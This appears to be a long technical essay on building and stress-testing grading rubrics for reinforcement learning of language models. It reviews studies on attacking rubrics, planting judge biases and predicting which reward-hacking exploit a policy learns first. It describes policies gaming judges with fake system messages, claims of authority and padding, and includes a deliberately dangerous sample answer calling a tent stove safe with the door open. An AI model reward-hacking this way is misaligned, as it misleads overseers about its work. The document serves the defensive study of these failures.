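Adversarial training needs a label that marks the response as bad. When the rubric has a gap, as with the hot-iron answer, anyone who applies the rubric correctly will mark the response as good.

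Adversarial search can also miss errors that every available judge makes. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search depends on disagreement between reward models, so their adversary can miss a bad response if all the models overrate it. For the same reason, a search that compared gpt-oss-120b with a judge trained to imitate it could easily have missed the invented policies.

Finally, some habits are harmful only when they become common. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model using only a reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. No single reply of this kind is a mistake, so there is no individual example to label as bad. The researchers also retrained the reward model on the undesirable behaviours they had discovered, but the policy still learned to hack it.

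## Attacking and repairing a rubric before training

Retraining the judge doesn't help when the rubric itself lets a bad answer through. Someone has to find the fault in the criteria and fix it, and the cheapest time is before training, when a bad answer costs a few minutes of reading instead of a wasted run. A developer can work through these steps:

1. Draft the criteria.
2. Write the worst answer that still gets full marks.
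3. Show it to someone who knows the subject but hasn't seen the rubric, and ask whether it fails the user.
4. If it does, revise the rubric to catch the fault.
5. Grade the bad answer again and check that its score has dropped.
6. Grade several good answers that take different approaches, and check that they still score well.

The developer then returns to the second step and keeps all the answers to test later versions of the rubric. The reader in the third step shouldn't see the rubric, because they might start grading by it. This reader also catches false alarms, since whoever writes the bad answer can mistake an unusual approach for a fault.

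### Two rounds on a vague criterion

Suppose a camper asks whether they can leave a gas stove burning in their tent overnight to keep warm. The draft rubric has two equally weighted criteria, "Explains the risks clearly" and "Suggests another way to keep warm".

The first attack is an answer that tells the camper to leave the stove on all night but keep it away from the fabric, because tents catch fire in seconds. It explains one risk clearly and recommends a warmer sleeping bag, so a judge could reasonably give it 2/2. The independent reader points out that it never mentions carbon monoxide, which could kill the camper in their sleep. The developer replaces the vague criterion with two specific ones: "States that a burning stove can fill a tent with deadly carbon monoxide" and "States that a burning stove can set a tent on fire". The answer now scores 2/3.

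The second attack mentions both dangers and the sleeping bag, but says the stove is safe if the door is slightly open. It scores 3/3, although a gap in the door doesn't reliably stop carbon monoxide from building up. The developer adds the criterion "Tells the reader not to burn the stove in the tent, even with the door open", and the score drops to 3/4.

Checking a good answer then shows that it can score the same as the dangerous one. A short, correct reply might be "No. Even with the door open, a stove in a tent can kill you with carbon monoxide. Take a hot-water bottle to bed instead." It also scores 3/4, because it doesn't mention fire. In a GRPO group, the two answers would get the same advantage. The developer can fix this by weighting the criteria: 5 for telling the camper not to do it, 3 for carbon monoxide, and 1 each for fire and the alternative.

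| Answer | Draft | After round 1 | After round 2 | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns only about fire | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/10 |
| Says an open door makes it safe | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 5/10 |
| Short and correct | 2/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 9/10 |

After the first round, the rubric ranked the open-door answer above the correct one. The developer would have missed this if they had regraded only the answer that prompted the repair.

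### Automating the attack

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most explicit automated version of this procedure, a system called RubricArmor. One language model drafts the rubric, then acts as the attacker, writing a response and stating what is wrong with that response. The same model also acts as the independent reader, which sees the task, the response and the alleged defect, but not the criteria or the scores. It also repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. A separate judge, usually GPT-4.1-mini, grades each response, and the score s is the share of criteria met.

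Let R be the current rubric, R′ the revised one and y the attacker's response. An attack succeeds if

s(y, R) = 1 and q = 1

where q is 1 if the reader confirms that the defect is present and substantially harms the answer. RubricArmor accepts a repair if

s(y, R′) < 1 and b = 1

where b is 1 if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees the judge's verdicts under both rubrics. Its instructions are to reject repairs that exclude valid answers, or that lower the score without addressing the defect.

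The loop ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted repair. Those three can include rounds in which the attack succeeded but no repair passed, so the loop can end with a known fault still in the rubric.

Every criterion must also be *atomic*, *self-contained*, and *non-overlapping*. An atomic criterion checks one requirement that the judge can decide on its own. This leaves less room for the common judge error of crediting an answer that meets only part of a criterion. A self-contained criterion states the facts or values the judge needs. "Explains the risks clearly" isn't self-contained, because it doesn't list the risks that matter. Non-overlapping criteria don't give a response points twice for the same thing.

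The acceptance rule is fairly weak. The open-door answer would satisfy its first condition at 3/4, even though it tied with the correct answer. RubricArmor also doesn't grade any good answers to check whether a repair would exclude valid ones. It relies on the reviewer to notice, so a developer who uses it still has to do the sixth step.

### Why the attacker should write a whole response

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better. A rubric got a pair right if the better response scored higher, and ties earned half credit. The best earlier method, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Chasing the Tail* (2026), refines criteria by comparing strong responses.

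| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draft rubric from a single prompt | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes defects but writes no response | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes a passing response but doesn't seek a defect | 72.80% |
| Method from Zhang and colleagues | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The full method gained 7.0 points over the draft, while the two partial versions gained 4.3 points combined. Both partial versions also skipped the reader's confirmation, so the experiment doesn't show how much that step contributes by itself. It may matter a lot, because when the attacker only described defects, accuracy on one difficult set of chat responses fell from 74.67% to 69.08%, below the draft rubric's accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalize valid responses.

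The gain also depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, RubricArmor raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 still gained 5.4 points on the chat responses.

### Reading for known faults

A careful read can find many common faults without an attack. To develop their catalogue of nine, Aich and colleagues had experts critique 85 rubrics from five sources. GPT-5.2 grouped the first critiques into candidate types, and the experts revised the list over four rounds. Each type comes with rules for deciding when it applies, which roughly amount to these questions:

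| Fault | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Does the rubric define or illustrate words such as "clear"? |
| Ungrounded verification | Does the judge have the answer, tolerance or source needed to check this? |
| Non-atomic criterion | Could an answer meet half of it? |
| Missing criterion | Does some requirement in the prompt have no criterion? |
| Rigid criterion | Would a good answer fail for taking another route? |
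| Redundant criteria | Would deleting one change only the points? |
| Hackable rubric | Could padding or keywords earn full marks? |
| Misaligned criterion | Does it reward something the user didn't want? |
| Miscalibrated weights | How much of the score survives failing the main requirement? |

The criterion "Explains the risks clearly" fails the first question because "clearly" is subjective and the rubric doesn't define it. Under this catalogue, a subjective word is acceptable if the rubric gives examples or a rule for applying it, so the developer could have kept "clearly" and defined it.

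A language model was unreliable at identifying faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into 60 expert-written rubrics, producing 720 damaged versions. They calculated 17 measurements of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were and how much they overlapped. On the 480 versions with half of the criteria affected, a simple classifier used these measurements to identify the type of fault correctly 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same 480 versions and 60 undamaged rubrics, and was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

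The comparison favors the classifier, which used the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, something a developer with a new rubric doesn't have. The more useful result is that Claude reported faults in most sound rubrics, which is a good reason to confirm a fault with an actual bad answer before repairing it.

In the same experiment, merging criteria made a rubric worse but raised its average relevance, because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A system that writes rubrics automatically and optimizes for average relevance will therefore tend to produce compound criteria.

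### Testing criteria on strong and weak responses

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use sample responses to decide which criteria to keep. For each task, they collect five responses from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. They then calculate each criterion's edge:

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's responses − pass rate of the weaker model's

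If four of the five stronger responses meet a criterion and one of the three weaker ones does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything in the prompt. In the next step, *negative probing*, a model writes deliberately weak responses whose defects the rubric may miss. A reviewer that sees only the task and the response lists the response's defects, and another model call turns any that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Finally, a model tries to write a response that satisfies the whole rubric, and a reviewer looks for what is still missing.

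Unlike RubricArmor, Rubricon doesn't require the weak response to get full marks first, and its steps don't include regrading that response afterwards. Negative probing still produced the largest gain of any step in the first round. The researchers ranked eight responses to each task by the generated rubric and by an expert's rubric, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Negative probing raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. After two full rounds it reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. But in predicting which of two responses people preferred, Rubricon was 59.8% accurate and the best alternative was 59.3% accurate, a difference well within the margin of error.

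Filtering criteria by edge assumes that whatever the stronger model does is better. If that model pads its answers more than the weaker one, a criterion against padding will have a negative edge, and Rubricon may remove it because it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10. A developer should read criteria below that threshold before deleting them.

### The case for negative criteria

An example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows why a rubric that is good for ranking models can be risky for training. A user asks about over-the-counter medicine for a friend who has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe. The first rubric had 19 criteria, and its ranking of eight responses correlated with the physicians' ranking at 0.613. Adding four criteria lowered the correlation to 0.420. Removing seven then raised it to 0.925.

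All seven removed criteria began with "Does not", such as not reassuring the user that they could safely manage the situation at home, or not recommending over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment. Rubricon removed six of them as "shallow", meaning that an evasive or weak response could satisfy them. Tkachenko and colleagues add that future responses are unlikely to contain the flaws these criteria prohibit, and that a rubric can't cover every possible failure.

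That is reasonable when comparing finished models that don't make these mistakes, but in training the policy keeps changing. If all eight responses in a GRPO group meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the advantages. If the policy later starts reassuring people with swollen throats, the criterion lowers the score of the responses that do so. Keeping the criterion requires some judge calls and perhaps introduces some grading errors, but without it the rubric may have no penalty for a fatal mistake. The physicians' rubric for this prompt penalized eight kinds of failure.

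It's true that an evasive answer earns points from criteria of this kind. A blank reply got 4/14 on the rug rubric for not recommending bleach. Tkachenko and colleagues use a formula that would give it nothing:

score = (sum of w·g over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and faults have negative weights. The blank reply now gets 0/10. With the penalty of 6 for recommending heat, the careful rug answer gets 7/10 and the padded one gets 4/10. Under the earlier formula, they got 17/20 and 14/20.

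For GRPO, this choice makes no difference. The earlier formula adds the same constant to every response's points and divides by a different total, and both changes cancel out in the advantages. But the size of a penalty relative to the positive points matters. If the penalty for heat were 12 points instead of 6, the padded answer would score −2/10, below the blank reply. That may be right for an answer that ruins a rug, but similar penalties across many prompts could train a policy to give blank replies. Grading a blank reply is a quick check for this.

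Rubric generators tend to write far more criteria about what to include than about what to avoid, so developers usually have to add criteria of the second kind. The best ones target specific, harmful mistakes that a plausible answer might contain, such as calling the stove safe with the door open. A general criterion such as "contains no false claims" covers more, but the judge has to know which claims are false. A few faults, such as the verbose self-evaluation that *AdvancedIF* penalizes, can appear in response to any prompt, so criteria against them can go in every rubric.

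### When a specific criterion is easier to attack

Some criteria apply to many prompts, so a fault in one can affect a whole training run. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested such criteria in two ways.

First, they wrote five paraphrases of each criterion and had DeepSeek-V3 grade the same 500 pairs of responses with each one. For the criteria they derived from human preferences, the average rank correlation between results from different wordings was about 0.60. So paraphrases that seemed equivalent to the writer often changed which responses the judge favored. A developer can run this test without writing any attacks.

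Second, an attacker model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, wrote 500 responses per criterion that were meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. An attack succeeded if DeepSeek-V3 gave the response at least 7 out of 10 and Mistral-Large-3, without access to the score, labelled it an exploit. The success rate was 46.4%.

The repair system chose from seven kinds of edit. These invented versions show how each could apply to the tent question:

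| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Apply only if the user asks about burning fuel in an enclosed space. |
| Rule out surface signs | General warnings such as "be careful" earn nothing. |
| Cap the score | No more than 2 out of 10 if the answer calls the stove safe. |
| Split the criterion | Grade fire and carbon monoxide separately. |
| Describe something observable | Replace "explains clearly" with "states that carbon monoxide can kill". |
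| Name a known trick | Naming carbon monoxide without giving its effect is not an explanation. |
| Stop minor points from compensating | Other points count only if the answer advises against the stove. |

Each revised criterion could have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming. The system accepted an edit only if fewer attacks succeeded and agreement between judges did not drop too far on separate development data. The attack success rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the limit on lost agreement, the attack success rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

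These rates are approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses, and their majority judgments confirmed 72.7% of the model's exploit labels and found the other flagged responses acceptable. The model also did not flag three of the 19 exploits the people identified.

Roy and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often against some vaguer criteria. A criterion requiring evidence for every claim gives an attacker a clear target, such as a response full of citations that don't support its claims. A vague criterion such as "helpful" or "explains the risks clearly" allows so many kinds of response that the attacker may struggle to find a clear violation, so it might do well in such a test without being a better criterion. Attacks on one method's criteria succeeded only 29.7% of the time, but on one dataset those criteria applied to an average of just 3% of prompts.

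Reducing successful attacks barely changed how accurately the criteria predicted human preferences (65.0% before, 64.9% after). Agreement with preferences and resistance to attack are therefore separate properties, at least for these criteria. RubricArmor's 77.09% measures agreement with preferences, so it isn't evidence of resistance to attack.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Attacks remove points from bad answers, but when every answer in a group is good enough to get full marks, the policy has nothing to learn from and attacks don't help.

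Zhang and colleagues argue that reward hacking begins at the top of the reward scale. In their theoretical analysis, the key problem is a reward that can't reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Untrained policies rarely write excellent responses, so the researchers also use rewritten responses and responses from stronger models. A reward trained directly on these could learn incidental features, such as a stronger model's style. The researchers instead derive rubric criteria by comparing varied, high-quality responses, because criteria can describe what makes the responses good and leave out the rest.

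Two answers to the tent question might both warn about carbon monoxide and advise against the stove, but only one adds that a headache and nausea are reasons to get out of the tent immediately. Comparing them suggests a criterion about recognizing the symptoms. Adding many criteria this way could reward ever longer answers, so the developer should also ask whether the better answer is better because it leaves something out.

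### Evidence from training

The studies differ in how directly they tested what happens when a policy trains on the rubric:

| Study | Tests without training | Tests with training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (RubricArmor) | Agreement with known preferences | Benchmark scores of three trained models |
| Tkachenko and colleagues (Rubricon) | Agreement with expert rubrics and human preferences | Scores of one trained model on physicians' criteria |
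| Roy and colleagues (PReMISE) | Success rate of attacks, agreement with preferences | None |
| Aich and colleagues | Recognition of faults introduced on purpose | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Theoretical analysis | Report substantially less reward over-optimization |

Yang and colleagues generated rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small Qwen models with GRPO. They scored each model on five measures, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. In the other two, both on Qwen2.5-7B, *Chasing the Tail* did slightly better, but it fell behind once the benchmarks adjusted for length or style. On AlpacaEval, for example, RubricArmor scored 39.6% against 40.0% for *Chasing the Tail* before the length adjustment, and 33.6% against 31.9% after it.

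This suggests that RubricArmor's gains came less from padding, and the researchers call it indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in training and GPT-4.1 was the judge in testing, and these related models may share some errors. The policies also improved on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, with the largest relative gains in completeness. Accuracy rose too, but another method's rubrics raised it more for two of the three models.

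Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the policy trained on rubrics from the best alternative, and it was ahead at every checkpoint. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and testing. Claude Sonnet 5 scored both policies about 0.17 lower, but the gap between them remained. The lower scores may mean that Sonnet is stricter, or that both policies learned to satisfy the training judge in particular.

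Neither study reports whether the training reward kept rising after an independent measure of quality had stopped improving. Yang and colleagues trained policies on both the draft and the repaired rubrics, so they could have tested the repairs directly by counting how often each policy used the exploits the attacker had found.

### What repairs cost

Rubricon's final rubrics were 19% to 82% longer than its first drafts. On HealthBench, the average grew from 17.9 criteria to 23.4. Grading eight responses on every criterion separately would take about 187 verdicts per prompt instead of 143. Longer rubrics aren't always better. When Tkachenko and colleagues pooled their five drafts, the resulting rubrics averaged 103 criteria but agreed less with the experts than Rubricon's, which averaged 32. RubricArmor mostly rewrote existing criteria, and its average on JudgeBench rose only from 4.36 criteria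 to 4.66.

Repairs can also make a rubric reject good answers. Tkachenko and colleagues tried comparing responses with an expert's answer and turning the differences into criteria. They abandoned this because the new criteria required the expert's particular choices. In the tent example, this method could have produced a criterion that the answer recommend a hot-water bottle, and an answer suggesting a warmer sleeping bag instead would fail it.

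The attacker may have the same gaps in knowledge as the judge. RubricArmor uses the same model as attacker, reader and reviewer. If that model treats an open door as making the stove safe, it won't write the open-door answer as an attack or confirm the defect if someone else writes it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reader's mistakes can end up in the revised rubric. Using a reader from a different model family should help, but an expert should read the attacks for prompts where a mistake could injure someone.

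No search can list every fault. In one of RubricArmor's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The revised rubric catches that error, but the next answer could give the wrong population or name the wrong river.

Three rounds without a repair are weak evidence that no exploits remain. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding an existing exploit in each round, and the rounds are independent, it will miss the exploit in all three about 34% of the time. The policy gets many more attempts. In the RubricArmor experiments, each policy wrote about 48,000 responses (eight per prompt in each of three passes through the data), and a trick it learned on one prompt could spread to the others.

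## Estimating which loophole a policy will find first

Testing a rubric and its judge usually turns up more faults than a developer has time to fix. Some won't matter because the policy never writes anything that would exploit them. Lyu and colleagues propose a way to identify the dangerous ones before training, and test it on judges that compare maths answers with a reference.

### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. An exploit's *exposure* is therefore how often the untrained policy produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying by the number of responses in a training step gives the undeserved rewards to expect per step:

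rewards per step = N · p · a

Here N is the number of responses, p is the share of them that use the exploit, and a is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

Lyu and colleagues train on 256 responses a step. If the policy writes one pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, that pattern would be rewarded about 6.2 times a step (256 × 0.04 × 0.61). A second pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the policy writes in only 0.3% of responses, would be rewarded about 0.7 times a step. Testing the judge alone would make the second pattern look like the worse flaw, although the first is rewarded nine times as often.

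### The audit in steps

1. List the exploits to check and write a detector for each.
2. Submit each exploit to the judge as the answer to several hundred problems, with the same prompt and settings as in training, and record the share it accepts.
3. Sample several thousand responses from the policy that is about to start training, and record how often each exploit appears.
4. Multiply the two shares and rank the exploits.
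5. Measure what share of all the sampled responses the judge accepts. Be sceptical of any highly ranked exploit that it accepts only about that often.
6. Write the prediction down before training starts.

For the second step, Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems and the exact strings they expected the policy to write. A single string's acceptance rate could differ from its category's average by as much as 67 percentage points. For the third step, they sampled 4,000 responses. An exploit that appears in none of them could still earn up to about 0.19 rewards a step, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold first.

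### The main experiment

To test the idea, the researchers had to vary how often a policy wrote each exploit while keeping the judge the same. For the exploits, they used 14 patterns from earlier work on empty and misleading answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of these patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the patterns' shares of the training examples, so that each pattern made up 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

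Each policy then trained for 300 steps with one of seven judges as the only reward. Four of the judges were used in 24 runs. Half of these runs were on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half were on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. Nine more runs, all on hard problems, used the other three judges, which had been held out to test whether the results would carry over. The last three of the 36 main runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

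An exploit counted as found when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares four ways of predicting it:

| Predictor | First exploit named correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Production rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
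| Low accuracy of the judge | can't name one | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 24 runs with the first four judges, the false-positive rate alone has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure. Testing the judge is therefore nearly enough for a developer who only wants to know which flaws are harmless. Exposure is much better at predicting which exploit will come first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit did not rank highest on either factor alone.

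The judge's general accuracy was a misleading guide to how easily it could be exploited. For example, the fine-tuned judge was easier to exploit than its original model, even though it was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. The first exploits had each collected a few hundred rewards by then, so those that earned rewards faster took off sooner. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step t to the exposure x, in rewards per step, and their fit comes to roughly

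t = 281 / x^1.03

The pattern that receives 6.2 rewards per step should start to increase rapidly around step 43, and the one that receives 0.7 should do so around step 410, after these runs had ended.

### Predictions recorded in advance

The researchers also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training them. In six, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of its two factors. These are the three pairs, with figures from the first of two runs on each:

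| Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Rewards per step | Predicted start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim of authority** | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 82 | 60 |
| Unsupported claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | | |
| **"{"** | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 62 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | | |
| **Unsupported claim of a proof** | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 84 | 60 |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | | |

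In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern in bold, as exposure had predicted. Exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, but within the recorded window of about half to nearly twice that step.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might do after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none. In the two runs that blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, exploitation was delayed by only 10 and 20 steps because the policy moved on to another pattern. A developer who patches only the exploit at the top of the list should expect to gain little time.

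The miss was informative. Exposure favored a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall. Writing the message was therefore barely better than writing a typical response. The policy exploited a claim of authority instead, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. This suggests a second score, based on the advantage an exploit can expect:

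p · (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. The fraction is about 0.09 for the fake message and 0.80 for the claim of authority, so each use of the claim pushed the policy nearly nine times as hard. In the main runs, this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974). It would still have predicted the wrong pattern in this run, because it ranked a third pattern first.

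### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts the first exploit, but the policy may later switch to another. The less common pattern had the higher acceptance rate in four two-pattern runs. In three of them, it took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern and had replaced it by step 300.

This happens because GRPO compares each response with its group. Early on, when the judge accepts about a fifth of responses, an exploit with a 69% acceptance rate earns a positive advantage. Once that exploit fills most of the group, 69% is roughly the average, so an exploit that the judge accepts 86% of the time earns a positive advantage and the first one becomes less common. This requires the policy to still be writing the second exploit. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's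 responses, and the first exploit stayed.

How often the policy writes each exploit strongly affects which one it finds first, while the judge's acceptance rate has more effect on the policy's behavior at the end of a long run.

### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 rewards a step went nowhere.

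In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. In a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only response in its group that receives any reward.

An exploit's average advantage includes the attempts that the judge rejects. Suppose the judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time. If it accepts 21% of responses overall, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.41, and the exploit's average advantage is (0.61 − 0.21)/0.41, or about 1.0. If it accepts 65% overall, the average advantage is about −0.1, and training discourages the exploit. This can happen on easy problems because honest work earns more reward there. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't change the sign,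 which depends only on whether the exploit's average reward is above the overall average. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write code for graphics processors, describes the same mechanism. When the model was too weak to write correct code, copying the reference code was probably the only way to earn a reward. Starting with a stronger model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

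Difficulty may also make models attempt exploits more often. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as puzzles got harder, in most games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made the honest work longer while keeping the available exploits the same, and the exploit rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.2%. Neither study trained models on the tasks, but a higher attempt rate during training would expose a policy to loopholes more often.

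It would be wrong to conclude that easy prompts are safe under a rubric. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave a single pass or fail, so a correct answer already earned everything and an exploit couldn't add to it. A rubric can pay for an extra on top of a good answer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this kind of reward by training a model with 1 billion parameters on writing tasks with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver":

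| How the task was scored | Task score | Steps until half of responses said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the task was impossible, but it also spread quickly when the task was trivial. In both cases every response got about the same task score, so most of the difference in reward came from the bonus. The word spread more slowly on moderately difficult tasks because getting better at the task also earned reward.

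### How far the result extends

The main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so their 12 successful predictions amount to fewer than 12 independent tests. All the evidence comes from one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with known answers. The patterns were also known beforehand, so the audit would not have predicted an exploit that nobody had listed.

The biggest limitation is that the patterns were planted. The three policies without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The original policy wrote the 14 patterns so rarely that they would have earned less than 0.03 rewards a step even if a judge had accepted every one. Other models may write such patterns much more often from the start. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained learned to answer "Thought Process:" without planting.

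A low starting rate seems to delay exploitation more than prevent it. Prime Intellect rewarded different words in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 48% when the run ended at step 100. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) disguised leaked answers as small calculations, which made the loophole harder to use. The model took longer to exploit it but ended with nearly the same reward.

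Exposure is also less reliable for comparing different training set-ups. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 coding runs and found that a policy that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its responses cheated. Sampling more responses per prompt could bring that point forward. Putting easy problems first could too, perhaps because it left the hard ones, where honest successes are rare, until the end. The paper also describes a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts the timing for a new set-up. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up. Lyu and colleagues varied little besides the judge, the problems and the planted patterns, so their result ranks exploits within one set-up.

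### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

Wang and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking separates a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, studied discovery in open-ended tasks. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores a response against the rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature:

reward = rubric score + α · b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts collecting the bonus in ways that lower the rubric score.

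They tested four biases, one at a time: particular words, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

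| Bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers praise themselves and so do 32 of 100 poor ones. The odds are 20 to 80 and 32 to 68, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.53.

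Wang and colleagues conclude that policies find a bias sooner when the behavior it rewards tends to appear in good answers. GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring response, so a warm closing that happens to appear in good medical answers becomes more common along with the good advice. Self-praise appears more often in poor answers, so at first their lower rubric scores offset some of the bonus it earns.

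The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each task has only three biases, and most of the odds ratios are at or below 1, so the results mainly show that features of poor answers take longer to spread. The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the biases and report that the relationship held, but their figures don't clearly support this. With α at 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet the policy found the word bias at step 133 and the format bias at step 316. The same reversal occurred with α at 1.0. The policy did find both biases sooner when the bonus was larger.

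### Discovery, spread and two runs without hacking

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, regardless of the bonus size.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard the format is to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the particular words 100% of the time, the warm tone 99%, self-praise 95% and the format only 66%. A policy that gets the format wrong a third of the time when asked for it will often miss the bonus. Exposure doesn't account for this difficulty, because a policy can find an exploit early and still need a long time to do it reliably, though the evidence for this is one slow case.

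In two of the eight settings, warm tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, the policy never learned to exploit the bias, although the bonus was just as large. The researchers suggest that these features are so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to discover them. If so, testing the judge alone would have given both biases the wrong priority.

A loophole that a policy finds late can still lower its score the most. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus on HealthBench started hacking at step 460 and finished with a score of 36.1, below both its score of 42.8 before training and the 47.4 of a policy trained without a bonus. The policy that found the warm tone at step 68 finished at 43.2.

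### Where the two accounts meet

Both accounts say that an exploit spreads when the policy writes it and it earns more than the alternatives. Lyu and colleagues concentrate on how often the policy writes it, and Wang and colleagues on what else the response earns. One formula covers both:

pull = p · (average reward with the feature − average reward overall) / s

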